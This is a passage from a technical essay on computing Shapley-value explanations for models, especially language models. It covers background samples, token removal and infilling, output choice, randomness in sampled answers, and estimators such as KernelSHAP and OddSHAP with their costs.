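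Results varied widely across pairs, with standard deviations over $200 for every method in the table. The true conditional values for this dataset are unknown, so some of the gap between $172 and $234 may be estimation error. Xu and colleagues were also arguing for their own alternative. Even so, the results suggest that the choice of value function matters, and the team reported similar variation in models of polymers and drugs.

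In a simpler check, they changed the floor area of 500 houses by up to 250 square feet in either direction, kept every other feature the same, and compared the change in predicted price with the change in the floor-area score. The conditional version assigned much of the price change to features that had not changed. The marginal version came closer but still did not match the price change, because a feature's average effect over all coalitions differs from its effect when all the other features are present.

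### The background sample

The largest figure in the table comes from k-means, which is meant to approximate the marginal version. It replaces a large dataset with a few cluster centres, so there are fewer rows to average over. Chen and colleagues recommend it when only a small sample is practical, because it covers the data better than a few random rows. But in the house-price model it moved the estimate by $88 per square foot, more than the $62 difference between marginal and conditional draws, and it ranked floor area above grade. A cluster centre may not resemble any real house, and averaging a nonlinear model over a few centres can give a very different result from averaging it over the rows they summarise.

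With random rows, the errors are easier to predict. A marginal Shapley value is the average of the baseline Shapley values over the rows of the background distribution, as Chen and colleagues note, so a random sample gives an unbiased estimate. In the second example, using the row (0, 0) as the baseline gives scores of 6 and -5, and using (1, 1) gives 0 and 0. These average to the marginal scores of 3 and -2.5. With ten random background rows, the score of x1 has a standard deviation of 0.95 around its true value of 3, so one run might give 1.8 and another 4.2. With 1,000 rows, the standard deviation falls to 0.09.

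A small background sample can also change how features rank. In Sundararajan and Najmi's sum of two features, suppose that each feature equals 2 half the time. The true scores for (2, 2) are then tied at 0.5, but a sample of ten rows will usually put one feature ahead by chance. The same problem affects features with nearly equal scores in larger models. Readers can't tell how much of a ranking is noise without knowing the size of the background sample.

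However large the sample is, the scores still depend on which population it comes from. In the same example, if the first feature is usually 2 and the second usually 1 in one group (p = 0.9 and q = 0.1), the input (2, 2) gets scores of 0.1 and 0.9. In a group with the probabilities swapped, it gets 0.9 and 0.1. Both rankings are correct because each compares the input with a different average.

Chen and colleagues treat the choice of background group as a useful option. If the background contains only older men, the scores explain why one older man's predicted risk of death differs from that of other older men. Watson centres his method on this choice. He argues that people who ask for an explanation usually have a comparison in mind. Someone with an average credit score may want to know why it isn't better than average, so the mean of the whole dataset is the wrong starting point for her.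 She may also want a comparison with people of her own age. If everyone in the background is her age, replacing her age changes nothing, and age drops out of the explanation.

Xu and colleagues shrink the background to a single similar case, much as estate agents value a home by looking at a recent sale nearby. In their example, having 430 square feet less than the comparison house accounts for a $27,000 reduction in the predicted price. This is a baseline Shapley value with a baseline that the reader can look up. Because the two houses are alike, swapping features between them is less likely to create an impossible house. The method depends on a good match, and Xu and colleagues warn that suitable comparisons become scarce in data with many features and that unusual cases may have none.

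## Removing words from text and choosing the output to explain

When a house's floor area is removed from a model's input, it can be replaced with the floor area of another house in the dataset. Words are harder to replace because the fifth word of one review has no relation to the fifth word of another. Anyone who computes Shapley values for text therefore has to decide what to put in place of a removed word, and whether words are the right units to remove. If the model writes text instead of returning a score, they also have to decide how to turn that text into a number.

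### Choosing the players

Tokens are the obvious players, since they are what the model reads, but a single token often means little on its own. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes the text features of an open-source explanation library, mentions a tokenizer that splits "spending" into "sp" and "ending". Removing one token can also change a fact instead of hiding it. Removing "Palm" from "Palm Coast", for example, leaves the name of a Florida city that doesn't exist. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for tables written out as text, gives the example of "Age: 50", which becomes "Age: 0" if the 5 is removed. *TabSHAP* avoids this by making each whole field a player.

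Larger units suit longer texts. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) present MExGen, a framework that scores sentences first and then splits a few of them into phrases or words. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) treats the documents that a summary draws on as the players. Miglani and colleagues treated the four worked examples in a prompt for classifying an enthusiastic film review as the players. All four lowered the model's confidence in "Positive" compared with a prompt that had no examples, and the one that lowered it most was a glowing review labelled "Positive".

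*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) lists the ability to redefine a player as a group of tokens as an advantage of Shapley values. But regrouping creates a new game, so the group's score is generally not the sum of its members' scores. The table below shows this for "not very good", using the classifier scores from earlier. The last column gives the absolute value of one score as a share of the sum of all the absolute values.

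| Players | Scores | Share of the player containing "good" |
|---|---|---|
| not / very / good | -19, +2, +8 | 28% |
| not very / good | -16.5, +7.5 | 31% |
| not / very good | -19.5, +10.5 | 35% |

When "very good" is a single player, it gets 10.5, although its two words get 2 and 8 separately. In the middle row, the score of "good" falls but its share rises, because the small positive effect of "very" now cancels part of the negative effect of "not".

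In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) reports the same pattern in prompts that researchers use to simulate customers. One prompt asks a language model to choose between a $200 flight that takes five hours and a $350 flight that takes two. The players are the words, and a placeholder replaces each missing word. In the revised version of the paper, which tests current open-weight models, the two prices and two travel times received only 11.2% of the credit for Muse Glimmer's answer, and the other 45 pieces of the prompt received the rest. The largest single score went to the letter "B" in the instruction to answer A or B.

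For another model, Qwen 3.8 27B, the prices and times received a median of 19.1% of the credit across sixteen versions of the question. That share rose when Mohammadi grouped words into larger players, but the remaining words still received more than a third of the credit even when they were all pooled into one player. A statement such as "the price accounts for 10% of the answer" therefore means little without a list of the players.

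Analysts often hold some text fixed instead of treating it as a player. *TabSHAP* fixes the instruction, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest ignoring template text such as "Context:". Fixed text is present in every coalition, including the empty one, so its effect goes into the starting value v(∅) and no player gets credit for it. If Mohammadi had fixed the instruction, the influence of the letter "B" would not have appeared in the attributions.

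### What the model reads in place of a word

Suppose an analyst removes "not" from "The film was not good". There are at least six ways to do it.

| Method | What the model reads | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The film was good" | Later words change position, and what remains may be ungrammatical or mean something else |
| Mask or unknown token | A special symbol between "was" and "good" | The model may never have learned what the symbol means in this task |
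| Padding token | The symbol that normally fills unused space | The symbol now appears in the middle of a sentence |
| Zeroed embedding | A row of zeros in place of the word's numerical representation | No real word has this representation |
| Attention mask | A position that the other words cannot draw on | The analyst needs access to the inside of the model |
| Infilling | "The film was very good", "The film was not good" and so on, averaged | The scores also depend on the model that fills the gap |

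Deleting a word is the simplest way to remove it and works with any model, but it shifts the position of every later word. *COFT* (2026), a method for reducing bias in a model's reasoning, instead replaces each sensitive word with as many mask symbols as the word had tokens, so the original and masked prompts stay aligned position by position.

A mask token makes most sense for a model such as BERT, which was trained to predict masked words. Models trained only to predict the next token lack this training. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless uses a mask token with large language models, and claims that it removes a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts". *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) gives reason to doubt this. It tested diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions and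 so encounter masks throughout their training. Their performance still fell as the number of mask tokens grew, even after extra training meant to prevent it. Masks are therefore unlikely to be neutral for other models.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a study of models that read images and text, still replaces words in the question with the padding token. Miglani and colleagues warn that both deleting and padding words can produce text unlike natural language, for which a model's output may not be reliable.

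Miglani and colleagues advise replacing each detail with another that fits the sentence. In their example prompt, "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include", the replacements could be "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor" and "Her". An analyst can also draw names at random from a list of common first names. They suggest grouping details that go together, such as the city and the state, since otherwise some coalitions would pair Seattle with Florida.

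With this approach, "Palm Coast" gets a score of 1.08 for the log-probability of "golf" as Dave's first hobby, which means that on average the town makes golf about 2.9 times as likely as its replacement does. The score has a clear meaning, but it is always relative to the replacement. "Palm Coast" would have scored much lower if the replacement had been another golfing town. The advice also works better for names and places than for words such as "not" or "because", which have no neutral alternative.

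### Text unlike anything in the training data

Shapley values depend heavily on broken text because, when words are added in random order, on average only half of the other words are present when a given word is added. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that deleting a single word barely reduces a classifier's accuracy. But they also note that LIME, which removes half of the tokens on average, often leaves text with large grammatical errors. In Mohammadi's flight question, removing one price from the complete prompt changes the answer by several times that price's Shapley value. The Shapley value is smaller because it also averages over prompts in which the price is surrounded by placeholders and means little.

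Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) examine the problem in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Earlier critics had objected that nobody could tell whether a drop in confidence came from losing a word or from the strangeness of the altered text. Hase and colleagues consider this objection too weak because, for a given trained model, replacing the word clearly caused the drop.

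They argue instead that people expect an attribution to reflect how the model learned to use a word as evidence. Suppose a classifier learns sentiment from a dictionary of single words, and an analyst then removes each word by masking it. Every score now compares the classifier's output on a word with its output on a lone mask token. The classifier learned nothing about that token in training, so its output there depends on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. Two classifiers that learned the same sentiments from the same dictionary could therefore get different attributions.

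Hase and colleagues compared removal methods using BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on two datasets, with ten random seeds for each combination. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell, assuming that it falls further when the altered text is less like the text the model was trained on. Attention masks and mask tokens reduced accuracy least. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zeroed embeddings than with mask tokens, and RoBERTa's was up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with attention masks. Accuracy with infilling was often more than 10 points lower than with the best method.

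The poor result for infilling may be due more to the measure than to the method. If the missing word in "The film was ___" was "good" and the infilling model inserts "bad", the text is still natural and the classifier should change its answer. Accuracy doesn't distinguish this correct change from an error caused by unnatural input.

Hase and colleagues also propose training the classifier on incomplete text as a remedy. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. Accuracy on intact text fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Accuracy on incomplete text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

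This works well for someone who is building a classifier and can accept a slightly worse one. It doesn't help explain a model that is already in use, since retraining produces a different model. The copies also train the classifier to predict an answer from a few scattered words, which may not contain enough evidence for any answer.

BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards, and there is less evidence on newer models. Mohammadi repeated the analysis of Qwen 3.8 27B, first deleting the missing words, then replacing them with random tokens, and also tried other output scales. The median share attributed to the prices and travel times stayed between 16.4% and 24.6%, compared with 19.1% originally. This is reassuring about the total, but the scores of individual words could still have changed substantially.

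However, Mohammadi also found that adding four invisible characters after the flight question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, and that adding five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's from 0.915 to 0.593. Since even empty space can change a model's output this much, no placeholder can safely be assumed to be neutral.

Using edits instead of words as the players avoids broken text. In a second analysis, which Mohammadi calls the edit game, each player is a small change to an intact prompt, such as "Option" for "Flight" or a semicolon for a comma, so every coalition is a readable question. Ten edits give 1,024 versions of the flight question, and Mohammadi added "only" before the lower price in each. For Muse Glimmer, "only" raised the probability of the cheaper flight in 347 versions, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. However,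 an edit game explains the difference in output between two wordings, not the answer to a single wording, which a word game tries to explain.

### Infilling and predictable words

Infilling seems to solve the problem of broken text by using a second language model to replace each missing word with plausible alternatives. These replacements depend on the words that remain, so infilling is the text version of the conditional approach.

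Pham and colleagues show that replacing a word with BERT's suggestions can hide the word's effect. In one of their examples, a classifier judges whether "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" contradicts a sentence about people preparing cars for racing. The words "hot" and "air" matter to a human reader. But when "hot" is removed, BERT assigns a probability of 0.9997 to "hot" as the replacement. The classifier's average output over BERT's suggestions can therefore differ from its output on the original sentence by at most 0.0003 in probability, however much the classifier relies on the word.

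"Air", with a probability of 0.9877, has nearly the same problem. Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers three times, and the scores for both words stayed near zero, so those scores don't measure anything about the classifier.

This result comes from experiments with BERT classifiers that removed one word at a time. The same arithmetic applies to current models, and a better infilling model makes the problem worse because it can guess more of the removed words. The effect is weaker in a Shapley calculation because some coalitions also lack "air" and "balloons". The infilling model then can't easily guess "hot", so the word can earn some credit. But a word that the classifier ignores can then get credit too, as with conditional values for tables.

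There is some evidence that infilling helps when many words are missing. Pham and colleagues also used BERT to fill the gaps in LIME's altered texts. This consistently improved LIME in tests that retrain a classifier after changing the highest-scoring words. It did not make LIME's scores agree better with the words human annotators had marked.

### Choosing the output

A classifier already returns numbers. For a model that writes text, the usual choice is the probability of one fixed answer, which can be the answer the model gave to the full prompt or any other text of interest. The analyst attaches this answer to each altered prompt and reads off the probability of every answer token, given the tokens before it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues average the logarithms of these probabilities:

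$$v(S)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p\,(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x_S)$$

Here x_S is the prompt with only the players in S present, and y is the answer, which has ℓ tokens. Captum uses the sum instead of the average. For a single answer, this multiplies every score by ℓ and leaves each player's share of the total unchanged.

The choice between probability and log-probability matters more. Take a prompt with two words, a and b. The probability of a certain answer is 0.001 with neither word, 0.01 with a alone, 0.5 with b alone and 0.51 with both. (The numbers are illustrative.)

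| Output | Score of a | Score of b | Share of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0095 | 0.4995 | 2% |
| Log-probability | 1.16 | 5.07 | 19% |
| Log-odds | 1.18 | 5.77 | 17% |

Adding a raises the probability by only 0.009 when it comes first and 0.01 when it comes second. Changes in log-probability depend on ratios, and a makes the answer ten times as likely when it comes first but only 2% more likely when it comes second. So 99% of a's log-probability score comes from its effect on a prompt with no other words in it, the kind of input on which the model's behaviour is least meaningful.

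Both scales are valid. Probability suits someone who wants to know why the answer appeared, and log-probability can pick up influences on answers that remain unlikely. Because the share of a changes almost tenfold between the two scales, researchers have to state which one they used.

Log-odds can also compare two specific answers. Mohammadi uses the log-odds of "A" against "B" to explain why the model chose one flight over the other. This partly provides the contrastive explanations that Kumar and colleagues found missing from Shapley values. Chen and Guo (2026) note in *Shapley in Context* that additivity makes such comparisons easy. A word's score for the difference between two class probabilities is the difference between its scores for the two classes.

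Some outputs discard information about a player's effect. *RepoShapley* (2026) explains code completions, with retrieved pieces of code as the players, and compares three outputs: the log-probability of the target completion, its textual similarity to what the model writes, and whether the two match exactly. If adding a piece of code to a coalition makes the target completion much more likely, but not likely enough for the model to write it, the piece gets no credit from that coalition under exact match. Log-probability gave the best results when *RepoShapley* used the scores to train a filter for retrieved code.

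### When the provider returns only text

Many commercial models return an answer without its probabilities. The analyst can still send each altered prompt to the model and use the similarity between the new answer and the original as the value of the coalition.

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) deletes tokens from the prompt, joins the remaining ones, and runs the model on the result. It represents this response and the response to the full prompt by their word counts, with more weight on rarer words, and calculates the cosine similarity between the two sets of counts. The similarity is 1 for identical responses and 0 for responses with no words in common.

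Counting words is a crude way to compare meanings. Suppose the original answer is "Yes, the drug is safe". With equal weight on every word, "No, the drug is not safe" has a similarity of 0.73 to it, and "Yes, pregnant patients can take it" has 0.18. A word whose removal reverses the medical advice could therefore get a lower score than one whose removal only changes the phrasing.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several alternatives. One compares embeddings of the two answers, which are numerical representations of their meaning. BERTScore also compares meanings, but token by token. BARTScore uses a second language model to measure how likely the original answer is, given the new one. Another uses a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, which should handle the drug example best. On summarisation and question answering, some of these text-only measures gave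 attributions close to those based on log-probability. How close depended on the model and the task. People also judged some measures more faithful than others that had seemed equivalent in automated tests. The largest model tested had 20 billion parameters and is now several generations old.

Similarity measures show that a word changed the answer, but not in which direction. *TabSHAP* has this limitation too, although it uses probabilities, because it scores how closely the model's distribution over classes matches the original one. A field that makes the model more confident and one that makes it less confident can both count as moving the distribution away from the original.

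*TokenSHAP* also departs from the Shapley formula. For each word, it takes the average similarity over the sampled prompts that contain the word and subtracts the average over those that don't. If the sample includes every coalition, this gives the Banzhaf value. When the sample is the smallest the method allows, with only the prompts that are missing one word, it ranks words exactly as deleting them one at a time would. *TabSHAP* adopts this procedure and describes it as a tractable proxy for Shapley values.

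Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested their method, *TokenSHAP*, by inserting random words into prompts. On average, it scored the real words 0.033 higher than the inserted ones. The gap was 0.019 when they asked Llama 3 to rate the words and 0.017 when they assigned scores at random. Random scores should produce no gap on average, so about half of *TokenSHAP*'s advantage may come from the test setup.

A single response may also be unrepresentative. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) replaces one token at a time with synonyms, samples 40 responses each to the original and altered prompts, and measures the distance between the two groups' embeddings. It doesn't compute Shapley values, but this distance could serve as the output of a Shapley game. Small scores may be noise, because the distance is rarely zero even when both groups come from the same prompt.

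For short answers, an analyst can estimate the answer's probability by counting how often it appears in repeated samples. Forty samples are enough to tell a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.9, but an answer with a probability of 0.01 will usually not appear, so its estimated probability is zero and its logarithm is undefined.

### What sampling does to the axioms

The Shapley axioms assume that every coalition has one value. Most language model applications sample each token from the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) work out the consequences in *llmSHAP*.

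Efficiency is the first property to fail when the model's answers vary between calls. In a game with players a and b, the value of the prompt with only a is used in both players' scores. It is compared with the empty prompt to measure what a adds, and with the full prompt to measure what b adds to a. Normally the two uses cancel when we add the scores up. But if the analyst calls the model separately for each use, the value might be 0.8 the first time and 0.6 the second. Each use has a weight of one half, so the scores add up to 0.1 more than they should.

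Naudot and colleagues compare four variants, including a sliding window that calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring words at a time and keeps all the other words in the prompt.

| Variant | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer every time a coalition is needed | No | Yes | Yes |
| One stored answer per coalition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
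| Deleting one word at a time | No | Yes | Yes |

The entries for symmetry and dummy guarantee less than they seem to. As Naudot and colleagues explain, they mean that a word scores zero if it makes no difference in any of the observed answers. This hardly ever happens when the answers are random. Even if a word has no effect on the model's probabilities, the answers with and without it will differ slightly, and these differences give it a nonzero score. Storing the answers doesn't prevent this, because the prompts with and without the word are different coalitions and each gets its own random answer.

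Storing one answer per coalition restores all the axioms, but the game being explained then depends partly on chance. A second run would store different answers and give different scores, which would also add up exactly. Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that this can make a model look less random than it is. They suggest averaging several answers for each coalition, which makes the scores more stable but does not restore efficiency if new answers are drawn each time a coalition's value is used. Storing the averages keeps the added stability and restores the axioms, because Shapley values computed from any fixed table satisfy them, but the averaging requires more model calls.

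Naudot and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini for a diagnosis from a list of symptoms and treated each symptom as a player. The version that reused stored answers stayed closest to the version that generated new ones, and deleting one symptom at a time matched it least consistently. They used a low randomness setting and tested only one model, so the disagreements could be larger with more randomness or other models.

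None of this applies when the analyst reads probabilities directly, because they are the same on every run apart from small numerical differences. Chen and Guo work in that setting and reach a more optimistic conclusion. They study financial text and ask whether Shapley values respect what experts know about it. One of their conditions is that a word's attribution must not be negative if the word never lowers the score compared with its baseline, whatever the rest of the text. They prove that baseline Shapley values satisfy this condition, because an average of non-negative contributions can't be negative.

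One example uses FinBERT, a sentiment classifier for financial text. "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter" scores 0.94, and the baseline sentence, "The company reported financial statement for this year", scores -0.04. Of the 0.98 difference, "strong" receives 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" -0.02, as a financial analyst would expect.

The guarantee holds only when the word's effect has the same direction in every context, and for many words it doesn't. "Strong" is good news before "earnings" but not before "headwinds". Chen and Guo argue that if a method behaves well in clear cases, we can trust it more in unclear ones. Behaving well in clear cases is a reasonable minimum requirement, but the theorem doesn't cover the unclear ones. The scores in their example also depend on a baseline sentence they wrote by hand.

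## Estimating the scores and what it costs

Once an analyst has chosen the players, the replacement for missing tokens and the output to score, the remaining difficulty is the number of coalitions, which doubles with every added token. A 20-token text has 2^20, or about a million. Scoring them all takes about 17 minutes at 1,000 model calls a second. A 100-token text has about 10^30, which would take roughly three billion times the age of the universe at the same speed.

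These figures are based on one call per coalition, which is enough when a mask token replaces every missing word. Averaging over 50 replacement texts or 50 sampled answers multiplies the number of calls by 50.

### Models that allow exact computation

For some models, a shortcut gives the exact scores without evaluating every coalition, as TreeSHAP does for decision trees. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether a shortcut exists depends on the model, the version of SHAP and the assumed distribution of the data. It separates fast cases, where the running time grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem, from hard cases, where a method that fast would also solve a large family of famous problems that have no known fast solution.

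| Model | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, and tree ensembles that predict a number | Fast | Fast | Fast if features are independent, hard for a finite dataset or a hidden Markov model |
| Weighted automata | Fast | Fast | Same as above |
| Tree ensembles that vote on a class | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks (sigmoid, and recurrent with ReLU) | Hard | Hard | Hard |

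A hidden Markov model generates data through a chain of unobserved states, so it can represent features that depend on each other. Weighted automata read a sequence one symbol at a time and multiply by a matrix for each symbol. Researchers sometimes use them as simplified stand-ins for neural networks.

The first row shows that conditional values are hard to compute even for a tree and dataset where marginal values are fast to compute, which adds a practical drawback to the earlier dispute over conditional values. The last row matters most for text because it shows that Shapley values for neural networks are hard to compute even in the baseline version, the simplest of the three.

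These results apply to exact computation in the worst case. A particular network may have structure that makes exact scores easier to compute, and sampling may still give a good approximation. Marzouk and colleagues analysed feed-forward and recurrent networks, not the transformers behind current language models, although it would be surprising if transformers were easier.

A follow-up paper, *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025), examines when Shapley values are fast to compute and when they are hard. A tensor network stores a huge table of numbers as many small tables that are multiplied together. When the small tables form a chain, known as a tensor train, exact marginal Shapley values are fast to compute. With enough parallel processors, the running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size.

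The same paper applies this to binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or -1. The problem stays hard when the number of layers is limited, but limiting the width of the layers makes it fast to solve. The layers of a language model are thousands of units wide and its weights take many more than two values, so the result is important in theory but does not yet provide a method for language models.

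The scores therefore have to be approximated. Chen and colleagues divide the algorithms into those that use the structure of one kind of model, which are much faster, and those that work with any model but produce estimates that vary from run to run. Most methods for text are in the second group.

### Sampling random orders

The simplest approximation uses the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orders of arrival. The analyst draws a random order of the players, starts from the empty text and adds the players one at a time, running the model after each addition to record how much the output changed. The analyst repeats this for many random orders and averages each player's changes to estimate its Shapley value.

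In "not very good", adding "good" changes the model's output by -3, -6, -3, +24, +18 and +18 across the six possible word orders, so its Shapley value is the average, 8. An estimate from only two random orders could be 21 (from +24 and +18) or -4.5 (from -3 and -6). The changes have a standard deviation of 12.2, so the typical error is 1.2 with 100 random orders and 0.6 with 400, since halving the error takes four times as many orders.

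The estimated scores add up to the correct total no matter how few orders the analyst draws. Within each order, the changes in the model's output sum to the difference between its outputs for the full text and the empty text, and averaging across orders preserves this sum. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

Each order of n players requires n - 1 model calls, plus two calls shared by all orders, one for the empty text and one for the full text. For a 200-token prompt, 100 orders take 19,902 calls. If the calls run one after another at a tenth of a second each, explaining one output takes 33 minutes. If a placeholder replaces each missing token, the model processes about 4 million tokens in total.

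### KernelSHAP

Permutation sampling uses model calls inefficiently because the output for each coalition contributes to the scores of only two players, the one just added and the one to be added next. KernelSHAP uses every call to estimate every score.

It does so by fitting the additive explanation model from earlier to the values of many coalitions at once. The fit minimises the weighted squared error

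$$\sum_{S}w(S)\Bigl[v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2,\qquad w(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

where the sum runs over every coalition except the empty and the full one. Two constraints handle those. The constant φ₀ must equal the output on the empty text, and φ₀ plus all the scores must equal the output on the full text. A theorem from 1988 by Charnes and co-authors guarantees that the fitted scores are exactly the Shapley values.

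With four players, the weights are 0.25 for a coalition of one player, 0.125 for two and 0.25 for three. With three players, every coalition has a weight of 1/3, so the three-word example is an ordinary least-squares problem with six data points.

| Words present | not | very | good | not, very | not, good | very, good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's score | -6 | 0 | 18 | -6 | -12 | 24 |
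| Sum of Shapley values | -19 | 2 | 8 | -17 | -11 | 10 |

The fit is poor, missing the score of "very good" by 14 and of "not" by 13. No other additive model that satisfies the constraints has a smaller squared error, and the coefficients of this one are the exact Shapley values. We therefore can't judge how well KernelSHAP has estimated the Shapley values from the quality of the regression fit.

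For longer texts, KernelSHAP fits the same regression to a random sample of coalitions. It draws them in proportion to their weights, which favours very small and very large ones. With 100 tokens, about a tenth of the draws are prompts containing a single token, and about another tenth contain all tokens but one.

The weight formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so both need special treatment. The R package shapr gives them a weight of a million, which forces the fit to pass very close to both (Aanes, 2026, *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement*). *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) calls such weights numerically unstable and solves the constrained problem directly, which makes the scores add up exactly.

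Drawing coalitions at random also produces duplicates. Aanes compares this to collecting picture cards, where the last few take far longer to find than the first few. He proposes sampling without replacement, so that every draw is a new coalition. In his tests on life-expectancy data, his method performed about as well as the existing one in shapr. Duplicates matter less for long prompts, where most draws are new.

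### Pairing each coalition with its complement

The most widely used improvement to KernelSHAP requires no extra computation. Whenever the sample includes a coalition, it also includes the complement, the set of all other players. For the phrase "not very good", a sample that includes the coalition "good" also includes "not very".

Practitioners had known for years that this usually helps, and Fumagalli and colleagues explain why. Any value function splits into two parts. The odd part is half the difference between a coalition's value and its complement's, and the even part is half their sum:

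$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\tfrac12\bigl[v(S)-v(N\setminus S)\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\tfrac12\bigl[v(S)+v(N\setminus S)\bigr]$$

The Shapley values depend only on the odd part, because in the even part a player's contribution to one coalition cancels its contribution to another of equal weight. Pairing separates the regression into independent problems for the odd and even parts, so the even part no longer adds noise to the estimated scores.

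The example shows how large this noise can be. Adding "good" changes the classifier's score by +18 when no other words are present, -6 when "not" is present, +24 when "very" is present and -3 when both are. In the odd part, the same four changes are 7.5, 9, 9 and 7.5, all close to the Shapley value of 8.

Permutation sampling benefits from the same idea if it follows each random order with its reverse. The average change for "good" over an order and its reverse is always 7.5 or 9. For the same number of model calls, the typical error is 0.7 from one such pair and 8.6 from two unrelated orders. The gain is unusually large here because the words mostly affect each other two at a time. Mayer and Wüthrich proved in 2025 that paired KernelSHAP is exact when no effect involves more than two players.

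Pairing can also increase the error, because two linked calls carry less independent information than two separate ones. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) works out when this happens for the unbiased variant of KernelSHAP, which replaces the regression with a weighted average. Pairing reduces this variant's error whenever the output never changes sign. Probabilities and log-probabilities meet this condition, but the log-odds between two answers may not, since one half of a prompt can favour answer A while the other half favours B. In Fumagalli and colleagues' regression tests, pairing did better on every dataset, though they too say this is not guaranteed.

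### Newer estimators at equal budgets

Recent estimators differ mainly in which coalitions they sample and what they fit to the results.

LeverageSHAP keeps KernelSHAP's regression but samples coalitions by their leverage, which measures how strongly one data point can affect a fitted regression. Here, this makes every coalition size equally likely. With 100 tokens, the share of draws with only one token present or only one missing falls from about 20% to 2%.

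RegressionMSR starts by fitting a flexible model, such as a set of decision trees, to the sampled coalitions. The fitted model h is a rough copy of the value function v, and its own Shapley values are fast to compute exactly. Additivity then gives

$$\phi(v)=\phi(h)+\phi(v-h)$$

so only the second term needs sampling. If the copy is good, the remainder v - h is small and so is its sampling error. If the copy is bad, the correction still leads to the right answer once the sample is large enough.

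Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP combines this idea with pairing. It uses fitted trees only to find which groups of players have large joint effects, through ProxySPEX. It then runs a regression that includes those groups alongside the single players and leaves out the even part. The regression needs more than ten calls per player. With fewer, OddSHAP returns the fitted trees' Shapley values uncorrected, so a 200-token prompt would need over 2,000 calls to benefit from the regression.

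Fumagalli and colleagues compared the methods, using about 100 calls per player, on problems where they could compute the exact answer. The table gives each method's mean squared error as a percentage of permutation sampling's.

| Estimator | Film reviews (14 tokens, 1,440 calls) | Images (16 patches, 1,705 calls) | Cancer data (30 features, 2,281 calls) | Crime data (101 features, 11,126 calls) |
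|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeverageSHAP | 12% | 29% | 29% | 28% |
| RegressionMSR | 5% | 8% | 273% | 21% |
| OddSHAP | 7% | 11% | 4% | 5% |

The squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of calls, so on the film reviews it would need about eight times as many calls to match LeverageSHAP and about twenty times as many to match RegressionMSR. Permutation sampling is therefore hard to justify for short texts, except for its simplicity.

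The figures come from OddSHAP's developers, but one of them, R. Teal Witter, also helped develop LeverageSHAP and RegressionMSR, and OddSHAP did not perform best in the text comparison. The small size of the text problem is a more serious limitation. Fourteen tokens have 16,384 coalitions, so 1,440 calls cover 9% of them. With 200 tokens, no feasible budget would cover a noticeable fraction. The crime data are closer to that size, and the newer methods keep their advantage there, but the model being explained is a set of decision trees.

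Results from tree models can be misleading for language models. Fumagalli and colleagues also tested a method that assumes no joint effect involves five or more players. On the cancer data, it had the lowest error of all the methods, less than a sixth of OddSHAP's. On the film reviews, its error was more than twice that of permutation sampling. They found that joint effects of five or more players remain strong in neural networks.

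*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* proposes another estimator, EASE, which uses 20% of its calls on a pilot sample to find the coalition sizes where a simple fitted model makes the largest errors, then samples those sizes more often. On six benchmarks drawn from five real datasets, EASE had the lowest error over most of the tested range of up to 200 calls per player. One benchmark used a vision transformer with 16 image patches as players, but none used text. EASE's lead over RegressionMSR shrank when the simple model already explained most of the variation.

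Adalina is designed for very large problems, where even storing a regression is a burden. It keeps a running average of the outputs and subtracts it from each new output before weighting. Subtracting a constant doesn't change Shapley values, so the estimate remains correct while its variance falls. Li and colleagues tested Adalina on decision trees with up to 3,072 features. It worked well for several measures related to the Shapley value, but they report that unbiased KernelSHAP can be significantly better for the Shapley value itself.

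### How many samples are enough

Li and colleagues also prove how many calls guarantee a given accuracy. If every coalition's value lies between -C and C, then with the best sampling scheme for unbiased KernelSHAP,

$$m=\frac{4nDC^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

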